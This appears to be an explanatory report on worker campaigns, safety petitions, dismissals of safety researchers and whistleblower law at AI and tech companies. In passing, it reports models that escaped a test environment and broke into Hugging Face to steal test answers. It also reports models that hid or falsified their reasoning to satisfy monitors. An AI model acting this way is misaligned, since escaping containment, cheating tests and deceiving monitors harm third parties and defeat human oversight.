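The later campaigns had worse results than the campaign against Maven, and people who took part give different reasons for this. The table lists some of the differences between the campaigns.

| Campaign | Business at stake | Obstacle to giving way | Main demand | What staff got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | About $9 million, by Google's account | Hopes of larger contracts | End one project and ban warfare work | Non-renewal and a weapons pledge |
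| Nimbus, 2024 | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Contract forbids a shutdown | End the contract | Nothing |
| Weapons pledge, 2025 | Future military sales | Google wanted the freedom to bid | Keep the pledge | Nothing directly |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Services to one military unit | A valued government customer | End all work for Israel's military | Partial cut-off |
| Pentagon, 2026 | Classified AI work | Threat of government punishment | Refuse, or set binding limits | Non-binding wording |

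Technology companies were hiring fast in 2018, but Google cut 12,000 jobs in a single round in 2023, and Meta announced 8,000 cuts in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) quotes a speaker at a rally who described an environment driven by fear.

That explains why fewer people might risk a protest, but it fits DeepMind poorly. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years, its human resources staff worry about people leaving, and its researchers are hard to replace. Axios reports that rivals had hired several of Google's top researchers by August. Fortune (2026) lists a bruising internal fight over defence contracts among the laboratory's troubles. If bargaining power in the labour market were enough, these employees should have succeeded.

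Part of the problem is that they hold this power individually. Turner points out that if several senior researchers threatened to resign together, Google could offer a few of them $15 million each to stay. Two such offers would cost $30 million, a small sum for Google, and the others would no longer know who was serious. Turner therefore relied on Dean alone, and the plan failed when Dean didn't act. A union tries to solve the same problem by organising more workers, but only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs are unionised, against about 10% in other work.

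**Rules on staff speech.** Google tightened its rules on political discussion at work in 2019 and fired several activists that year. The 2024 dismissals showed staff that they could still lose their jobs for activism. Managers also deleted some of Liguori's posts. Turner understood that the company disapproved of organising through large internal channels, so he used heart reactions to find supporters. Under rules like these, people need to see more colleagues join before they do so themselves, and a petition can then stall early.

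The numbers are consistent with this. The 600 signatures in 2026 came from about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, compared with nearly 5% for Maven. But the Maven letter circulated for months, much longer than the 2026 letter. In July 2026, 4,500 Google employees signed the petition for protection against layoffs, so staff were still willing to put their names to a demand. American law protects employees who organise over their own working conditions better than those who object to a customer, and many people may care more about their jobs than about Pentagon contracts.

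**Contract size.** Google told staff that Maven was worth about $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that the company hoped for far more later. Nimbus is more than a hundred times as large. Military work has also become a bigger market for the whole industry. In These Times cites an estimate that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with major technology companies from 2019 to 2022 totalled more than $62 billion. Size alone doesn't decide the outcome, since Google dropped its bid for the $10 billion contract in 2018. But it may have expected to lose that competition anyway, in which case it gave up little by following its principles.

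**Government pressure** best explains what happened in 2026. Google had just seen the Pentagon punish its competitor Anthropic for refusing, and the newsletter Platformer reported that the government had threatened to use a wartime production law against Anthropic. Google also sells a great deal to the government and faced antitrust cases. The Pentagon made no comparable threat in 2018. But such pressure can't explain the outcome of the Nimbus protests, or why Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the ultimatum.

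Turner's experience counts against the idea that later campaigns failed because they asked for too much. He wanted limits on only two uses and thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit, yet his framework had no more success than the 600-signature letter. Microsoft staff won a narrow concession after making a sweeping demand. A modest request probably helps only when someone with authority wants a compromise.

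How much staff could see of the way their work was used also matters. Maven was a specific project, and the Google engineers who worked on it knew what the software was for. Nimbus and the Pentagon agreement provide general-purpose tools whose use staff can't observe, so managers can answer an objection by saying that nobody has proved any harm. Microsoft acted once journalists supplied evidence of a particular use. As companies sell the same model to every customer, engineers will more often be in the position of the Nimbus protesters than of those who opposed Maven.

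Five cases are too few to separate all these influences, especially since several changed at once. The most likely explanation is that Google had little to lose by giving way in 2018. The contract was small and about to expire, the government didn't retaliate, and thousands of employees objected. In 2026 the company faced a powerful customer and a much smaller protest.

### When the customer isn't an army

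An ordinary software company seldom sells to an army, but its staff may still object to a customer. Suppose a debt collector wants to adapt the refund agent to chase overdue payments, and some of the engineers fear that it will harass debtors. These engineers lack the bargaining power of DeepMind's researchers, and at a British company with fewer than 21 workers, a union can't use the statutory recognition procedure.

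They do have some advantages. No government is likely to punish their employer for turning the customer away, and 20 signatures at a firm of 100 people represent a fifth of the workforce. The cases above suggest asking before the contract is signed or when it comes up for renewal, because withdrawing in between may mean breaking it. The engineers could also ask for a clause in the firm's standard terms that limits how often the agent may contact a debtor, with logs that the firm may inspect. If the customer later exceeds the limit, managers can use the logs to justify enforcing the clause. If the collector provides a third of the firm's revenue, though, the firm may give up even a well-drafted clause during negotiation.

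### How long Maven's gain lasted

Google let the contract expire, but other companies, including Palantir, took over the work and Project Maven continued. The protest changed who built the system more than whether the military got it. That was still a gain for employees who didn't want to build it themselves.

Google's weapons pledge lasted from June 2018 to February 2025. It limited less than many signatories of the Maven letter had hoped, because the company's principles had never excluded general military computing. Under those principles, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022. When it wanted to bid for more military work, it removed the pledge in a single announcement. Staff had asked in the Maven letter for a clear policy and its enforcement, but they never obtained any power over changes to the policy.

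Some of the effects outlasted the text. Eight years later, Pentagon officials still remembered Maven and doubted that Google would be a dependable supplier. Turner also reports that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review. If so, the company was still willing to refuse some work that is plainly about weapons. Weapons work under the classified agreement is harder to identify in such a review, because Google supplies a general model and the military decides afterwards what to use it for.

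## Safety petitions and dismissals at frontier AI developers

Google's employees mostly argued about a customer, while staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have more often argued about whether their company's own models are safe. Safety researchers have far better standing on that question than most engineers do, because their employer hired them to answer it and its executives say publicly how much it matters.

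### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter telling the board to reinstate him and resign. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered all of them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

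The signatories had two advantages that Turner's campaign at Google lacked: they could all go to the same place, and OpenAI couldn't keep running by paying a few of them to stay. But senior executives and investors wanted the same outcome, and many signatories also had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. The letter therefore shows that a near-unanimous threat to leave can defeat a board, but not that it would work against a united management.

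It also didn't strengthen safety oversight. Fortune (2024) reports that three board members who focused on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most work, lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who later resigned, told the magazine that people concerned with AGI safety were becoming marginalised.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing power to superalignment, its term for working out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) describes this as a four-year goal. The superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests.

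The pledge named a share but no dates, so nobody could say when OpenAI broke it. Even whole teams can be temporary. OpenAI has since disbanded its AGI readiness and preparedness teams as well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an internal test environment onto the open internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

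On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing development across all the leading companies. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and they didn't specify the tools, though these would presumably include ways for companies to check that their rivals had slowed too.

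The online user akrolsmir copied the list of 1,134 signatures on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes estimates of how many employees at three of the companies had signed by the first evening. The table adds akrolsmir's count for Meta.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Senior people who signed | Company's response |
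|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Chief executive and several co-founders | Supported the petition |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Chief scientist and chief research officer | Supported its aim |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | DeepMind's chief strategy officer and a safety vice president | No immediate reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Chief scientist for AI | Declined to comment |

The shares are rough because the headcounts come from LinkedIn. OpenAI's count kept rising, and the researchers the company later dismissed put the total there at 394.

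Signing this petition was probably safer than signing most. Nearly a quarter of the signatures on launch day were anonymous, and the website listed chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive near the top. In Granovetter's terms, a boss's signature should considerably lower an employee's threshold for signing. The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, though Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI. Management approval can't be the whole explanation, since more than 600 Google employees had signed the April letter against classified military work even though their managers opposed the letter.

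The wording also helped. Mowshowitz argues that people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it is time to slow down, and that "pacing" was easier to accept than "pause". Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns AI could wipe out humanity, thought the petition sacrificed too much clarity for broad support. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security incidents or the replacement of humanity. Both have a point. The petition is good evidence that many people at these companies want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence of what they would give up for it.

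### Asking the government or the employer

The 2023 letter demanded action from OpenAI's own board, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to act. A petition to an employer tests whether managers will make concessions, but managers can sign a petition to the government themselves, as many at Anthropic and OpenAI did.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a need to slow down but can't risk doing it alone. Even if two companies would both prefer that both slow down, neither does, because whichever slows alone can lose customers to the other. That was a reason to ask the government, which could change these incentives if it can verify a slowdown and penalise cheating.

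However, this argument applies only to measures that would put a company well behind its rivals. OpenAI could isolate its test models properly or admit outside auditors without waiting for Google. Mowshowitz thinks each company would benefit commercially from moving resources into safety research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another AI company, said when signing that he would like companies to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government gets involved. Employees could have made requests like these to their own managers alongside the petition, which would have shown how far the managers' support went.

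Later events don't show that the petition changed much. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it did so because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy. This suggests a threshold written years earlier influenced the decision more than the petition did, although OpenAI was also rewriting the policy. Altman had begun to talk about pacing, but ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that he connected it with the escaped models. The Hugging Face break-in probably influenced both the petition and the companies.

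After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown, President Trump publicly called such proposals a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Wang had signed the petition and, according to the researchers, coined the term "pacing". Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let two outside groups examine internal records for that investigation, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI.

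The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they worked within the company's norms at the time. OpenAI answered publicly the next day. In the table, the reasons given for the three dismissals as a group come from OpenAI's statements, and the individual reasons come from each researcher's account of what OpenAI told them.

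| | Reason for dismissal | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information; not dismissed for raising concerns | The reasons are a pretext, and rules for the investigation were still being written |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | Spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no secrets, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
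| Wang | Accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment.

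Rumours made the dispute harder to follow. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique behind Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. The researchers deny leaking it and say it undermined their work with other companies. They had also heard allegations about a memo to the board, but say OpenAI never raised those allegations with them.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI's silence about details is weak evidence of a pretext, since employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals for legal reasons. But its statement that the policies were clear is only an assertion. To judge it, an outsider would need the written rules as they stood at the time and the messages that supposedly broke them. They would also need some idea of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same, because even a real breach could be a pretext if managers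 ignored it in everyone else.

### Nobody knew where the line was

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a clear general rule against sharing confidential information but no clear rule for an investigation that depended on sharing some of it. The dismissed researchers say the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* lists him among the people who left the superalignment team. Aschenbrenner said he had sent a document about safety to three outside researchers for comments, after checking it for sensitive material, and that this was normal practice at the company.

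A workable rule would specify which outside groups employees may contact, what they may share without asking, and who approves anything else. It should also set a deadline for those decisions, because an incident investigation can't wait weeks for a lawyer. Managers should announce any change to the rule before they punish anyone for breaking the new version.

Balesni's account suggests that a line manager's approval may not be enough. He says he checked with his managers and discussed his work with board members and senior executives. An engineer in his position would be safer with written permission from the legal or security staff who would investigate an alleged leak.

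### Three recommendations

The researchers' letter recommends that OpenAI:

- embed outside safety auditors in the company, as Altman had promised on 12 September, and give them access like that of employees
- keep its most capable models monitorable, which mostly means that people can still read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts
- support open discussion between its own safety researchers and outside ones, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations

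An internal OpenAI memo said that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, though agreeing required little of it. The researchers had feared that their dismissals would become an excuse for ending the work with METR, but this did not happen. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists METR as one of four outside assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

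NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls OpenAI's pilot for embedding outside evaluators much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to review the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it doesn't meet the pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as part of keeping its commitments under a White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's promise.

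OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also cover employees' discussions with the assessors. This should help staff who deal with those four groups. It probably does little for someone who negotiates common safety commitments with people at other companies, as Balesni did.

### Has it made people afraid?

Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. They probably still hear from people inside, but they have an obvious interest in the claim, and nobody has published a count of concerns raised before and after the dismissals.

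The claim is plausible even though OpenAI dismissed only three people out of more than 10,000, because employees compare themselves with people who do similar work. If, say, 30 employees regularly dealt with outside safety groups, three dismissals would be 10% of that group. Unclear reasons for a dismissal strengthen the effect on colleagues, who may avoid all contact with outsiders if they don't know exactly what the person did wrong.

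OpenAI could check for this without asking staff to admit fear. It could compare how many safety concerns staff filed, and how many requests they made to consult outside experts, in the three months before and after 1 October. A fall would not be proof, since the end of the Hugging Face investigation would also reduce contact with METR. A fall in teams uninvolved in the investigation would be stronger evidence.

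### Employees' fears about unreleased models

In November, more than two dozen sources who knew about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told a journalist that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

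Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also disagreed about whether the companies should keep future models internal. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would put profit first, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

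Mills's report is good evidence that the disagreement exists and extends to whether to build the next model at all. It can't show how common each view is, because the sources are anonymous and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Some of the executives' public statements also closely resemble their employees' fears. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting Amodei's essay, wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. It is much easier to say this in public when the chief executive agrees, so a harder test is whether an employee can say that a particular model with a launch date isn't ready.

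Anthropic is right about internal models, and its point shows that release reviews can miss harm done during testing. The models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a review before launch would have come too late. The same could happen with the refund agent on a smaller scale. If the team tests it with the password to a shop's real payment account, a successful attack will pay out real money weeks before the review. The engineer should ask for a dummy account before the first test.

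### At a firm with no safety mission

If the maker of the refund agent dismissed three engineers, it could ignore the kind of letter that OpenAI had to answer within a day. So its engineers can't count on publicity to protect them or get them an explanation.

The firm's 12 engineers would also struggle to repeat the threat OpenAI's staff made in 2023, when Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Suppose nine of the 12 say they will leave unless the firm tests for prompt injection. That could stop the launch, but no other company has promised to hire all nine. They would have to look for jobs separately, and the threat would weaken as the first few found one. They would do better to ask jointly for the test without threatening to resign.

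Engineers elsewhere may find the idea behind "Pacing the Frontier" more useful than the petition itself. For example, a product manager might refuse a two-week test because competitors don't run one. Engineers at several firms could ask a trade association, or the payment companies they all depend on, to require the test for any agent that can issue refunds. Their managers could support this because rivals would have to run the test too. The engineers should involve their lawyers early, since competitors who agree to delay products may break competition law. One OpenAI signatory raised the same concern about a coordinated slowdown.

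Unclear rules about sharing information with outsiders are probably at least as common in ordinary firms. An engineer who finds that a hidden instruction defeats the agent may want to warn the company that supplies its model, or ask a friend in security for help. The message she wants to show them could contain a customer's name and order, so before sending it she should remove those details and get written permission that says what she may share and with whom. If she expects a dispute, she should keep the record in the company's own systems, because a hostile manager could punish her for sending copies to her personal email, which would be a real breach.

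## Whistleblowing and resignation

When nobody inside a company will fix a safety problem, an engineer can report it to someone outside or leave. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to somebody with the power to act on it. It includes calling a regulator or leaking to a journalist, but most people start by reporting to a manager, and most whistleblower laws also protect those reports.

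### What happened to people who exposed fraud

Too few people have blown the whistle on AI companies for anyone to work out the usual consequences. Corporate fraud offers many more cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

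Among these employees, 82% of those whose names became public said that their company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their responsibilities. The figure is based on the accounts of a few dozen people at most. It also leaves out employees who reported a problem quietly and got it fixed, so it greatly overstates the risk for someone who merely asks for a test. It is a fair guide to the risk of publicly accusing a large employer of fraud.

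In the earlier illustration, an engineer who asked an executive for a delay had a 2% chance of losing $50,000, and her expected cost was $1,100. If the chance were 82%, her expected cost would be $41,100. Few people stand to gain enough themselves to justify that, so a whistleblower needs savings, another job to go to, or a very strong wish to protect other people.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, lets a whistleblower who sues successfully keep part of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care differs in other ways too. Nobody offers a comparable reward for reporting that an AI product is dangerous, unless the company has also defrauded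 investors or the government.

Companies prefer to hear about problems before a regulator does, and many pay an outside firm to run a whistleblowing hotline. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed more than a million employee reports made through one such provider. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the next three years.

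A busy hotline is therefore probably a better sign than a silent one. The study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, since a well-run company may both earn its employees' trust and break fewer rules. Lawsuit counts also leave out harms that nobody sues over, such as a hiring tool's unfair rejections.

### California's law for frontier developers

SB 53, California's safety law for frontier developers, took effect in January 2026. It defines these developers as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the governor's request, had recommended whistleblower protections as a way to find out what these companies don't publish.

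The law's main protection applies only to "covered employees". The text on the legal website FindLaw defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The report must concern either a breach of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk".

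A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
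- escape the control of its developer or user

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies gaps in the law. On a literal reading, the law does not protect an employee who reports that they expect 49 deaths, or a huge cyberattack in which a person directs the model. It is unclear whether "covered employee" means a few people on the safety team or almost everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide. The law also excludes contractors, though frontier developers often use them for adversarial testing. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, lawmakers weakened every part of the bill to some degree before it passed.

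The law is stronger on proof. Under the section that FindLaw reproduces, an employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter a lot in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals. But SB 53 doesn't protect reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

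Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with directors and senior officers, except anyone the report accuses. LawAI warns that a company may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report when only a few people could have known the facts. The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is too small to deter a company of that size, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee.

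### New York, the federal government and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no protection for employees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that legislators removed a whistleblower section from an earlier draft. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said that New York's general labour law already covered most or all of it.

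The general law, as FindLaw publishes it, gives Bores's point some support. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors at any company who report a suspected violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The main limitation is that an employee must normally tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. This isn't required if, for example, the danger is imminent or she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence.

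The RAISE Act creates a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, the new state office must review incidents that developers report but only "may" review those that the public reports.

US federal law has no general protection for people who report dangerous AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the SEC and provides for rewards in large cases. These laws help employees if a company lies to investors about safety, but not if it openly launches something reckless.

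The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced that May, would partly fill this gap. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could report an AI security flaw or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could win back their job and twice their lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. In July, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues proposed amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) because the bill might not protect outside evaluators or people who report breaches of state AI laws. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, shows a different bill as the only AI bill that had become law.

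The European Union offers the broadest protection. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive already covered data protection, consumer protection and product safety. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's report. People can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. However, employees can report breaches only of duties that already apply, and the AI Act phases these in over several years.

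### Could the refund-agent engineer use these laws?

The company that makes the refund agent rents its model. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only builds on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer under New York's act, which takes its definitions from California's. The engineer therefore has to rely on general employment law.

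| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does it help the refund-agent engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Staff at frontier developers who deal with critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the frontier AI law | No |
| General California law | Any employee | Suspected violations of law | Only if she suspects a violation |
| General New York law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Suspected violations, and dangers to public health or safety | Only if she suspects a violation |
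| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Nobody | Critical safety incidents, without protection | No |
| Main federal laws | Mostly people who report fraud | Fraud on investors or the government | Rarely |
| Proposed federal AI bill | AI workers | AI security flaws and safety failures | Not yet law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | For some breaches, such as a leak of customers' data |

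Suppose she works in California and the firm launches without her prompt-injection test. If she complains to the attorney general, she probably has no protection, because launching a poorly tested refund agent doesn't normally break a law. New York's broader wording wouldn't protect her either, since losing money to a fraudster isn't a danger to health. An engineer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would be much better protected in New York than under California's general law.

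Suppose the sales team tells shops that the firm tests every agent against manipulation, and the engineer knows nobody tested this one. That could be an illegal deceptive practice. If she has reasonable cause to believe it is, California's general whistleblower law, as published by FindLaw, protects her whether she tells the attorney general or her own manager. It also protects her if she refuses to take part in something that would break the law.

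The wording of her first email can therefore affect whether the law protects her. "I think we should test this" is an ordinary request, but "We're telling customers that we tested this, and I believe that's illegal" may be a protected report. She should check with an employment lawyer before she sends it, and she shouldn't attach source code, because California's general law doesn't stop an employer from punishing an employee for breaching trade secret confidentiality.

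### What frontier developers promise

Company policies can go further than the law. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. Google's code of conduct also prohibits retaliation against workers who report a possible breach of the code or the law. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. In it, Anthropic also promised to protect staff who did so and not to use non-disparagement clauses, which ban criticism of the company, in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

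People can still dispute whether a company punished someone for raising a concern or for something else, which was the central question in the OpenAI dismissals.

Vague safety policies also make whistleblowing harder. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework breaks state law, so any employee can report it. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that these documents seldom commit a company to anything an employee could point to. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. An employee can hardly report a company for carrying on if it promised only to consider a pause. Seven of the 12 frameworks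 also scored zero on internal audit, which could have given a worried employee someone independent to talk to.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

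Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to take back equity, although Vox then published company documents with his signature. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless OpenAI had likewise agreed not to criticize them.

Few other disclosures about AI companies have worked so fast, because the documents were unambiguous and every current employee could see that the same thing might happen to them. OpenAI also lost little by giving way, as did Google when it later relaxed its own ban on criticism after Sofia Liguori's resignation. Employees at both companies gained more freedom to speak, but neither company changed a product.

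The freedom to speak after leaving affects what a resignation can achieve. On Hirschman's account, a company learns little from people who leave quietly, and OpenAI's terms gave departing employees a large financial reason to stay quiet.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, parts of which were in place by late 2026.

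| What the signatories asked for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No contracts that ban criticism over risks, and no threats to earned equity | OpenAI dropped its terms. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but not every ban on public criticism |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel at large developers, and directors see the reports. It doesn't require an independent body |
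| A culture of open criticism | No law requires one, and employees still disagree about whether their companies have one |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail | The EU directive protects some of them. SB 53 doesn't |

The letter was one of several sources of SB 53, which came more than a year later. But the signatories had described a specific gap in the law, which lawmakers can act on more easily than a general warning. The companies and the legislature conceded most on private reporting and least on public disclosure, which could do the most damage to a company's reputation.

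### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches. He therefore knew well how OpenAI assessed its products and what it told the public about them.

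Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he argued that failures are inevitable under this approach and that the stakes rise as the models improve. His example was OpenAI's failure to contain its own AI during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and use several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, so his complaint was about the company's pace and culture.

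*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Nobody has shown that it did any of this because of Robinson. Altman had promised embedded outside auditors three weeks before the essay appeared. OpenAI also shelved the launch of a new Astra model that week, but it did so because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

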